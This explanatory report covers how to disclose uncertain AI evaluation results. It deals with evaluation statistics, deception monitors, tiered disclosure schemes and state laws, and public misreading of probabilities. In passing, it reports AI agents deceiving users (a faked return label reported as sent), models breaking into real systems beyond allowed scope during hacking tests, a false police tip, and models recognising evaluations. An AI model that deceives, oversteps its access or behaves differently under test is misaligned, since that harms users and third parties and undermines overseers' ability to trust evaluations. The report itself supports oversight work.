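# Disclosing uncertain AI evaluation results to experts and to the public

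## What makes an AI evaluation result uncertain, and who might be shown it?

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. Developers, government institutes and independent testers run evaluations both before and after a system's release. Many results are low-confidence findings, which the evaluators think could easily be wrong, however serious they would be if true. Examples include a faint sign of deception and an estimate of hacking skill with a very wide margin of error. Someone then has to decide who else sees the finding. One proposal is to show it first, or only, to vetted experts, meaning people or organizations that have passed a check of their competence, trustworthiness or both.

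*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by operating software for a user. In one run, the user asked the agent to return a cabinet bought online and forward the return label to a friend. The label file was unreadable, so the agent wrote a text file, gave it the original filename, emailed it and told the user that it had sent the printable label. Suppose that a monitor, a program that scans agents' transcripts for signs of trouble, flags this run as possibly deceptive. The engineer who receives the alert has a score and a long transcript, but does not yet know whether the agent misled anyone or just mishandled a file. She could keep the matter within her team, or tell the customer, the company that trained the model, a regulator or the public.

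Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a monitor already in use at the company, which develops the Claude models. When the monitor detects a model trying to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Evaluations mostly produce a number: the share of tasks a model completed, the share of dangerous requests it refused, or a score for each transcript, which is flagged if the score passes a threshold. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by what is now the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how such numbers arise. Automated tests put many questions or tasks to a model, and software grades the answers. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand, usually trying each scenario only once. Uplift studies compare people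 who have the AI's help with people who have only, say, a search engine. The institute planned to run quick automated tests first, despite what it called their low accuracy, and to follow up surprising results with slower work, some of it lasting several weeks. The first round of such a plan produces low-confidence findings by design.

Evaluation results are uncertain partly because tests produce too little data. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true value. The interval for a rival with 87 correct answers overlaps heavily with this one, so the rival's lead may be luck. Safety tests are often smaller. When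 the UK institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A standard calculation (Wilson's method) gives an interval of roughly 11% to 35%. That interval accounts only for chance variation between runs, and doesn't show whether the model would do the same in a different set-up.

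Evaluators often understate this statistical uncertainty. The usual error bars rely on an approximation that works for benchmarks with thousands of questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) showed that these error bars are usually far too narrow for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Grading also adds errors. Researchers often use a second language model to mark the answers, and in one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a marker in "substantial agreement" with human raters produced a difference that looked highly significant but was entirely false. Adding test cases does not fix this, because a biased marker repeats its error on each one.

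Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and found that each had an internal signal that separates test prompts from prompts typical of real use with moderate reliability. A model that has this signal does not necessarily act on it, and the research reviewed in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) is mixed. One team trained a model to change its behaviour when it recognised a test, while another found that reasoning models that remark on being tested behave much as they otherwise would. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

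Even a model that behaves naturally in a test may meet conditions in use that no tester thought of. In September 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and had never included a hacking exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. When Anthropic built such a test afterwards, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Anthropic does not know how often those conditions arise in deployment, so nobody can convert the 82% into a real-world rate of harm.

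### What a flag is worth

Suppose the engineer's monitor catches 90% of deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. The 2% is its false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags. Suppose also that 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive. That is the base rate: how common the thing is before anyone runs a test. Among 100,000 transcripts the counts come out like this:

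| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| All | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 2,088 flags are real, about 4%. This share is the monitor's positive predictive value. With catch rate $s$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, it is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The flag is still informative because it raises the chance of deception from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 23. But the engineer will probably find an honest agent when she opens the transcript.

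The 4% figure depends on the base rate as much as on the monitor. Zhang and colleagues designed their tasks to put agents under pressure, for instance with orders from an apparent authority or with corrupted files. Their automated judge found deception in about 25% of runs by one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. On transcripts like those, about 94% of the same monitor's flags would be correct. A developer who measured the monitor on such a test set and quoted the result for ordinary traffic would overstate the share of correct flags more than twentyfold.

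Tightening the threshold reduces false alarms but also misses more real cases. To make half the flags real at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the false positive rate would have to drop from 2% to about 0.09%. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that reads a language model's internal activity while the model replays an agent's transcript. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught 21 of 37 runs containing false reports; at 1%, it caught seven. They counted false positives per turn of the conversation, and their agents' runs averaged 16 turns. If each turn independently had a 2% chance of a false alarm, about 28% of honest transcripts of that length would contain at least one. Real alarms probably cluster, which would lower that figure. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that such detectors' performance also depends heavily on the type of deception, and its results count against the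 idea of a universal detector.

Large scans also flag many transcripts and find few serious cases. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, a much broader target than deception. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the four known incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, from August 2026, describes another case. Anthropic had a model check those chats for harmful biological content, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Announcing "1,197 high-risk transcripts" before that review would have been accurate but would have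 misled most listeners.

### What a clean result is worth

Finding nothing leaves doubt as well. Say that testers run 300 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, about 4.9%. At 95% confidence the testers can therefore rule out rates above about 1%, and they cannot rule out anything lower. In general, $n$ clean tests at confidence $c$ give an upper bound of

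$$p_{\max} = 1-(1-c)^{1/n}.$$

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, calculates how many failure-free trials are needed to bound a failure rate with 95% confidence: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. It also warns that "a bound is not a measurement". The true rate may be zero, but a model with a true rate of 0.5% would also pass all 300 tests about 22% of the time, then fail about 5,000 times in a million uses.

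The tests must also be independent and resemble real use, and they seldom fully meet both conditions. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the judge found no deception in any of the 472 runs of Claude Opus 5 on which it reached a verdict. The tasks in these runs are variants of 257 originals. If the runs are treated as independent, the upper bound on the model's deception rate on such tasks is about 0.6%. If variants of the same original tend to give similar results, the effective number of tests is closer to 257 and the bound is closer to 1.2%.

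Developers' published results of 0% are even harder to interpret. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared several and found that they counted different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted challenges, with up to 30 attempts at each. When a developer reports 0% without a count or a rounding rule, readers can't be sure that there were no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that below a certain harm rate, a clean result is not informative evidence of safety. That rate depends partly on how many tests the evaluator can run.

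### Confidence and severity

How likely a finding is to be true is a separate question from how bad it would be if true. Anyone who reads the return-label transcript can be nearly certain of what the agent did, and the harm is small. An alert that an agent has been sabotaging its developer's safety research might have a 4% chance of being right, but the sabotage would be very serious if it were real.

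A single rating can blur the size of a risk with the evaluator's confidence in the estimate. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The Next Web reported that the company did this to reflect uncertainty and thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Someone who saw only the new label could not tell whether the risk had grown or Anthropic had become less confident in its estimate.

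Confidence can also vary within one finding. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its hacking incidents, in July 2026, it wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. By September it had withdrawn that explanation. It now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and it regretted basing such strong claims on the models' own statements. The break-ins were never in question. The company explained that it had kept its first analysis short to disclose quickly, so the public learned the facts sooner but was also given a wrong explanation.

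The confidence a result needs depends on what the recipient will do with it. A 4% chance of deception is ample reason to read a transcript, but accusing a company in a newspaper requires more confidence than that.

### The audiences, and four reasons for holding back

The developer can open the transcript, rerun the model and repair the fault, but it also has the most to gain from a mild interpretation of the result. A government can warn other agencies or order a remedy. Outside evaluators can check the developer's interpretation if they get enough access. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, had nonpublic evidence from Anthropic when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Trusted researchers elsewhere can try to reproduce a result. Journalists and the public can rarely rerun an evaluation, but they live with the consequences and can press reluctant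 companies and officials to act. ISED recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and for developers, and some institutions have turned such levels into formal tiers. A document can also exist in more than one version. For example, Anthropic (2025) had METR review its pilot report on sabotage risk and published the report with some passages redacted.

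Officials may want to drop the distinctions. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted visa applications to the US State Department, and Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false homicide tip. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, reported that a White House task force told the company it expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". Those events were confirmed, but the task force's statement covers "incidents" and sets no level of confidence at which a suspicion counts as one, so it gives little guidance to someone deciding whether to disclose a flag that is probably false.

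People may withhold a finding for any of four reasons. Readers may misunderstand it, for example by taking "2,088 flagged transcripts" to mean 2,088 lies. How often lay people and experts make such mistakes is a question for experiments. The details may help attackers, which is why ISED advises evaluators to leave working methods for defeating a model's safeguards out of public reports. The details may also be commercially valuable. For example, a capability estimate for an unreleased model would show rivals how far its developer has got. Finally, publication may harm people and organisations named in the finding. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) left out the names of the organisations whose websites its models had misused, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

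Of these four reasons, only the risk of misunderstanding is specific to uncertainty. The other three would remain even if further testing removed all doubt about the finding. An attack method that certainly works is more dangerous to publish than one that might, and a precise capability estimate is more useful to a rival than a vague one. Harm to named people is the least clear case, because a false finding can harm someone who did nothing wrong. But a true finding can also harm those it names, such as an organisation whose website does have the reported weakness.

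An evaluator who worries that readers will misread a result can publish the base rate and the interval next to it, or explain what a flag means, and then check whether readers understand. Explaining an attack method doesn't make it safe to publish, so the evaluator has to leave it out. ISED's guidance is consistent with this distinction. It lists uncertainty among the things evaluators should report, and recommends withholding dangerous test content, attack techniques, and test questions that developers might otherwise train their models on.

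## Which tiered disclosure schemes for AI evaluations exist?

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of the same result, under stated rules. ISED recommends a simple version that distinguishes between the public, trusted actors and developers. An industry body and several groups of researchers have developed more detailed schemes, all of them voluntary guidance or proposals. Three American states have put tiers into law. California's law is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

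### Three tiers for biological evaluations

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, assigns reporting tiers to 18 kinds of information in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The information comes from tests of whether a model could help someone cause biological harm. The scheme reflects the preliminary thinking of the Forum's member firms, which want to avoid information hazards and attention hazards. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information, such as a working method for getting dangerous answers out of a model. An attention hazard is a risk that publicity draws ill-intentioned people to a possibility they had overlooked.

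Tier 1 is public and includes the research question, the general method, the models tested, the participants' expertise, the main findings and the study's limitations. Tier 2 goes to trusted networks, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other AI developers. It adds the detailed methods, the full account of how someone might misuse the model, the techniques testers used to boost its performance, and the detailed interpretation of the results. Tier 3 covers a model's specific weaknesses, its training data and private test sets. This material stays with those who need it to manage the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency.

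Eight of the 18 items can change tier depending on the result. For example, the names of the tested models are normally public, but the Forum advises against naming one with an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk. Its advice is not entirely consistent, because one passage favours naming any model already on the market so that outside security experts can help, while a later passage recommends secrecy without repeating that exception. Evaluators may also share a weakness more widely once the developer has fixed it or after a preset period (the Forum's example is 12 months).

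The public would learn the model's accuracy on a test, an overall rating such as "medium" or "high" risk, and limitations such as low statistical power. Most of the reasoning that connects the score to the rating would stay in Tier 2, even though the doubt often lies in that reasoning. Biological tests usually measure performance on a safer stand-in for the dangerous task, such as spotting errors in a written laboratory procedure, so experts can agree on the score but disagree about how much they can infer from it about real weapons work.

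The Forum shares this reasoning only with experts because it might be hazardous, not because the public might misread it. It treats misreading as a reason to publish more, so it wants public reports to include limitations, partly because discussing them "helps prevent misinterpretation of findings".

Some experts want more openness in every category when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous capability. If the claim is true, the details are less useful to an attacker, and outsiders need them to check whether it is true. A report of zero failures, for example, means little without the number of tests. When a model has crossed a danger threshold, however, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall risk level. Readers who know this rule can therefore take a sparse report as a hint that the model has crossed the threshold. The scheme has no rule for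 a result whose margin of error spans the threshold, so evaluators must decide for themselves which approach to follow.

### What a public report should contain

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for publicly reporting the evaluation results that developers release alongside a new model. Its first version covers question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological capability. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a weak test can still be reported well.

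Much of the STREAM checklist deals with uncertainty. A report should give the number of test questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. It should explain which results would have ruled a dangerous capability in or out, and what evidence would show the conclusion to be wrong. Developers should also state how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and describe any notable disagreements about what the results mean. Under STREAM, such disagreements belong in the public report, but they would fall largely within the "detailed analysis and interpretation" that the Forum reserves for trusted networks.

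STREAM lets developers leave hazardous details out of a report if they give those details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Readers then get an outsider's judgement of the missing material, though they have to trust whoever wrote it.

A rule meant to keep details from lay readers also keeps them from unvetted experts, such as statisticians or virologists, whom a public report would reach. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist, notes that several developers already share many details with national AI institutes. It argues that fuller public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest better methods.

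### Weaker access, weaker claims

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tiered scheme for NeurIPS, a leading academic conference on machine learning. Under the proposal, authors who submit safety claims about frontier AI list each claim, name the evidence needed to check it and request a disclosure tier. In the default public tier, they release enough material for others to rerun the test. If release would create a material risk, a confidential panel examines the evidence and the paper includes a public summary. The last tier is for evidence too sensitive even for the panel, such as live tests of whether a model helps with weapons. Authors may mention a claim in this tier as context, but they cannot use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release.

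In the proposal's invented example of the middle tier, a paper claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 test prompts. The panel sees the prompts, grading instructions and scores, and finds the claim adequately supported within its stated scope. It also reports that the automated grader disagreed with the majority of human markers on about 8% of a 200-prompt sample, and that the paper's threshold calculation does not account for this error. Readers learn of a specific weakness in the evidence without seeing any dangerous prompts, whereas they would have learned much less from a bare "reviewed by experts".

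Penalising claims that nobody can check makes sense when the claims are reassuring, because a developer gains from being believed. But the rule would also apply to warnings. A researcher who found that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but could not show the evidence even to the panel, could report the finding only as context. That seems right for a conference deciding what counts as established science, but a government deciding whether to investigate a possible danger would still want to hear the warning. The proposal does not cover that decision.

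Authors choose the tier, but reviewers check the choice and the panel can overrule it. Authors who disagree can use the conference's appeals process, which is extended by one panel meeting. The pilot would handle at most five papers per conference cycle, and each would take an estimated 40 to 60 hours of panel time, so this kind of review could cover only a small share of evaluators' findings.

### Evaluators inside the company

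Panels and readers see only what a developer gives them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines a different arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. METR did the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

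The proposal assumes that relevant staff at the developer see the full findings before publication. For the public it sets out four options:

- Evaluators disclose nothing, not even that the assessment took place.
- They state that it took place, with its purpose and dates.
- They publish a summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations.
- They publish a detailed report, which adds the methods, the supporting evidence and the unresolved questions.

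Charnock and colleagues warn that merely stating that an inspection took place could create a false sense of security, because readers may assume the result was good. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter, partly because readers who can see the evidence can "distinguish well-supported conclusions from more tentative judgments". That distinction would be harder to draw from a summary.

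The developer could correct factual errors and remove sensitive material, but could not cut a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the cuts affected their conclusions. In practice, METR's reviews have let companies redact more than this. A looser option is an exit clause, which would let the developer block publication of the findings, so the public would learn only the evaluation's purpose and dates. That might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company withhold the reports that matter most.

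A separate set of steps determines who must act on a finding. Evaluators first take it to a senior employee responsible for safety. If it is particularly serious or remains unresolved, they take it to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government agency. Charnock and colleagues leave open exactly what should trigger each step, so an alert with a 4% chance of revealing sabotage could go to the board at once or wait until someone has read the transcript.

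Embedded evaluators could at least make such alerts easier to interpret. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, among other tasks, these evaluators review a sample of flagged transcripts and count the false alarms. From that count, they could estimate the monitor's positive predictive value in the company's own traffic, which outsiders usually don't know.

### Tiers in law

California's SB 53 splits disclosure between a company's website and the state. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), covered developers must publish a framework for managing severe risks and post a report before they make a new model available to others. They must also send catastrophic risk assessments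 to the state's Office of Emergency Services and report critical safety incidents.

The confidential channel covers models that companies use internally. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) requires large developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, by default every quarter. According to a legislative bill analysis, amendments removed these assessments from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential. The public may therefore learn little about a powerful model's risks while only its developer is using it.

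New York's law follows a similar pattern. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, and a state office has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

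When one of these large developers releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer also sends the state office confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office also receives reports of critical safety incidents. Both the summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, but the office may pass them to other government bodies. From 2028, the office will also send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents.

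Developers may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original text for five years, in case officials later want to check a redaction, but this requirement sets no date for publishing the text. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but members of the public get no right to sue.

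Illinois's law, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires annual independent audits of large developers. The California and New York laws do not, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for the audits and for large developers' framework duties. Summaries of internal-use risk go to the state's emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), and developers must report critical incidents to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations, as Charnock and colleagues note.

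*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would let more officials see each report without giving the public any more access.

### The schemes side by side

New York's law stands in the table for all three state laws, which Davis Wright Tremaine describes as "substantially harmonized".

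| Scheme | Audiences | What each receives | Who classifies | Appeal | Expiry of secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISED | Public; trusted actors; developers | General methods and results; sensitive details; full findings, including weaknesses | Evaluator | None | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Public; trusted networks; developer and some agencies | Main findings and limitations; detailed methods and interpretation; specific weaknesses and private data | Evaluator or developer | None | For weaknesses: after a fix or a preset period, such as 12 months |
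| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Public; independent third party | Full checklist without hazardous details; those details | Developer, with a third party's statement | None | None |
| Vishwarupe and colleagues (NeurIPS) | Public; confidential panel; nobody outside the authors' team | Material to rerun the test; restricted evidence; evidence too sensitive to review | Authors, subject to reviewers and panel | Authors can appeal | None |
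| Charnock and colleagues (recommended version) | Public; developer; board; possibly government | Detailed report with narrow redactions; full findings; serious or unresolved concerns | Evaluator, with limited redaction rights for the developer | Evaluators can escalate concerns | None |
| New York State Legislature | Public; state office; other agencies at the office's discretion | Framework and release reports; internal-use summaries and incident reports; copies of either | The statute; developer for redactions | No private right to sue; attorney general can act | None; developer keeps redacted text for five years |

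The only formal appeal against a classification is open to researchers who submit a paper to NeurIPS, and they already have the evidence. None of the schemes gives excluded readers a comparable way to argue that a restricted result should be public. Time limits on restrictions are almost as rare. The Forum's time limit reflects the fact that software weaknesses are often no longer dangerous once fixed. Tentative risk assessments also go out of date, as testers gather more data or developers retire the models, but none of the schemes would automatically release them.

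### Do any of them sort by confidence?

None of the schemes bases the choice of audience on how likely a finding is to be true. The Forum, STREAM and the NeurIPS proposal restrict information mainly because it is hazardous. Embedded assessments and New York's law also protect commercial secrets. Under New York's law, the audience also depends on where the model is used. Estimates of the risk from a released model go in the public summary, and estimates of the risk from internal use go to the state in confidence, regardless of how certain they are.

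The Forum uses the word "confidence" about hazards. Information should spread only when there is "high confidence" that wider circulation will not create one. ISED has the opposite default, which is to maximise transparency and withhold specific items for a reason. A hazard rule like the Forum's can keep uncertain findings among experts even if it doesn't mention uncertainty. Suppose a tester gets one alarming answer from a model and cannot reproduce it. She doesn't know whether the weakness is real, so she doesn't know whether describing it is dangerous. The Forum's default would restrict the description until someone is confident that it is harmless, while ISED's would require a reason to withhold it.

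New York's incident rule comes closest to making disclosure depend on confidence. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to establish "a reasonable belief" that one has. The act does not define the phrase, but a monitor's flag with a 4% chance of being right would be unlikely to meet it on its own. The act also defines incidents narrowly. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it, so even conclusive evidence of deception in such a test would not count. Developers send their reports to the state office, not to the public.

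The law also lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more. Its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time, so a company that publishes a tentative finding with proper caveats has some protection if the finding turns out to be wrong.

Where these schemes address uncertainty directly, they mostly call for more information. STREAM calls for measures of uncertainty, the NeurIPS checklist asks for them with every numerical safety claim, and the Forum puts limitations in the public tier. None of the schemes has a rule for withholding a result from the public only because it is uncertain. They rely on caveats to prevent misreading, which works only if readers notice and understand the caveats.

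## How do members of the public misread uncertain results?

Psychologists have tested how well the public understands uncertain findings, mostly with weather forecasts, climate reports and official statistics. Readers make three errors that need different remedies. Some misunderstand what a number measures, so the evaluator has to define it. Others understand the number but ignore the range around it, so the evaluator has to make the range harder to miss. A third group notices the uncertainty and decides that the source is ignorant or hiding something, a reaction that a bare warning of uncertainty can make worse.

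### A 30% chance of what?

In autumn 2002, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow means (*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, 2005). Respondents picked the best and worst of three answers: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of respondents in the European cities did. The Europeans preferred "30% of the time" and most often picked the correct answer as the worst.

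Most people could restate 30% as three in ten, but they didn't know the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. Speakers rarely notice when they leave it out. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in ten would have one. When he eventually asked patients how they understood this, he learned that many had expected problems in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

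Anyone who chose "time" or "region" believed that rain was certain, but the mistake barely affected what people said they would do. Those with the correct reading said the chance of rain would have to be 56% on average before they took an umbrella on an hour's errand, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region". But people can make that decision with only a rough sense that a higher number means more rain, whereas they need a better idea of what the number counts to decide whether to investigate an AI agent.

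The share of people who misread a rain forecast also depends on how researchers ask the question. In a 1980 study of 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, which Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss, only 3% chose "time" and 3% chose "area", perhaps because the other options were longer and more carefully worded. The University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that the psychologist Susan Joslyn found the same two misreadings in a later American study. She questioned 450 college students, and only about half of people understand such a forecast correctly, according to Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of innumeracy*.

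Forecasters caused some of the confusion. The Dutch weather institute's website explained a 30–70% chance as rain "in some places", and one of its scientists said that even meteorologists gave conflicting definitions. People who had been exposed to such forecasts for more of their lives understood them only slightly better. Gigerenzer and colleagues therefore recommend always stating the reference class, but they did not test whether their suggested wording works.

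People can misread AI alerts in the same way. If an engineer says that an alert has a 4% chance of being right, a listener might think that the agent lies in 4% of its tasks. Saying "Of every 100 alerts like this one, about four are real" makes that mistake less likely. Psychologists call such counts natural frequencies.

### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Many organisations describe probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, gives its phrases fixed meanings: "very likely" is above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

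*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community interpreted phrases such as "very likely". The volunteers read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability each phrase was intended to convey. Some saw only the sentences, others could also open the panel's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each phrase. Without numbers in the text, the median estimate was 86% for "very likely" and 33% for "very unlikely". With numbers, the medians moved to 90% and 17%, and the share of estimates outside the panel's ranges fell from 53% to 41%.

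The table of definitions helped much less, even though readers could open it with one click. Budescu and colleagues also asked readers for the lowest and highest probability each phrase could mean. For the four main phrases, about 14% of these ranges fell within the panel's definition when readers had the table, compared with 6% when they had no definitions. An AI developer that defines "low risk" in an appendix should therefore not expect most readers to apply the definition.

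A larger study in 2014 gathered almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, readers took the IPCC's probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% interpreted the phrases as the panel did, rising to 40% when the numbers appeared alongside. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) gives the public's mean estimates as 62% for "very likely" and 41% for "very unlikely". Interpretations also vary by language, and *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers departed further from the panel's definitions than British readers did.

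Some of this pull towards the middle may come from careless answers. When the right answer is above 90%, there is far more room to guess too low than too high, so careless guesses lower the mean. But carelessness would hardly explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely", because half the volunteers would have had to be careless. The benefit of adding numbers may be smaller in ordinary reading, since the people in these experiments had to give a number while looking at one.

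If readers treat statements about AI in the same way, they will underrate strong findings and overrate weak ones. For example, if an evaluator calls sabotage "very unlikely", meaning a 4% chance, many readers could think the chance is one in three. But none of these experiments used AI results, and readers may have different expectations about those results.

Budescu also suggests redefining the phrases to match ordinary usage. He and his colleagues derived new cut-offs from American answers and tested them on the Australian and British samples. About 40% of readers' estimates matched the new definitions, compared with 26% for the panel's. IPCC authors disagreed about whether to change anything, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Shreekant Gupta told them the panel should consider the findings carefully. N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change, because none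 of the policymakers at a recent launch had "raised any serious objection". The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the phrases, since people who misread a phrase seldom know it.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

An evaluator may fear that publishing a range will make the public trust the organisation less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single number, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the number with a sentence that mentioned "some uncertainty" and said the figure "could be somewhat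 higher or lower". Their average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was:

| | Number alone | Number and range | Number and vague warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the report's writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust from 4.52 to 4.31 could be due to chance. But when van der Bles and colleagues pooled their four online experiments, they found that a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague warning lowered it by 0.55. Trust in the source barely changed with a range (0.03) and fell a little with a vague warning (0.21).

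It is reasonable for readers to trust a number less when it is uncertain, and evaluators publish ranges partly for that reason. It would be a mistake for readers to distrust the people who disclosed the uncertainty, but giving a range caused almost no such distrust. The vague warning also gave readers less information, because they couldn't tell how large the possible error was. The experiments therefore support stating the size of the uncertainty, but they don't show that words are always worse than numbers.

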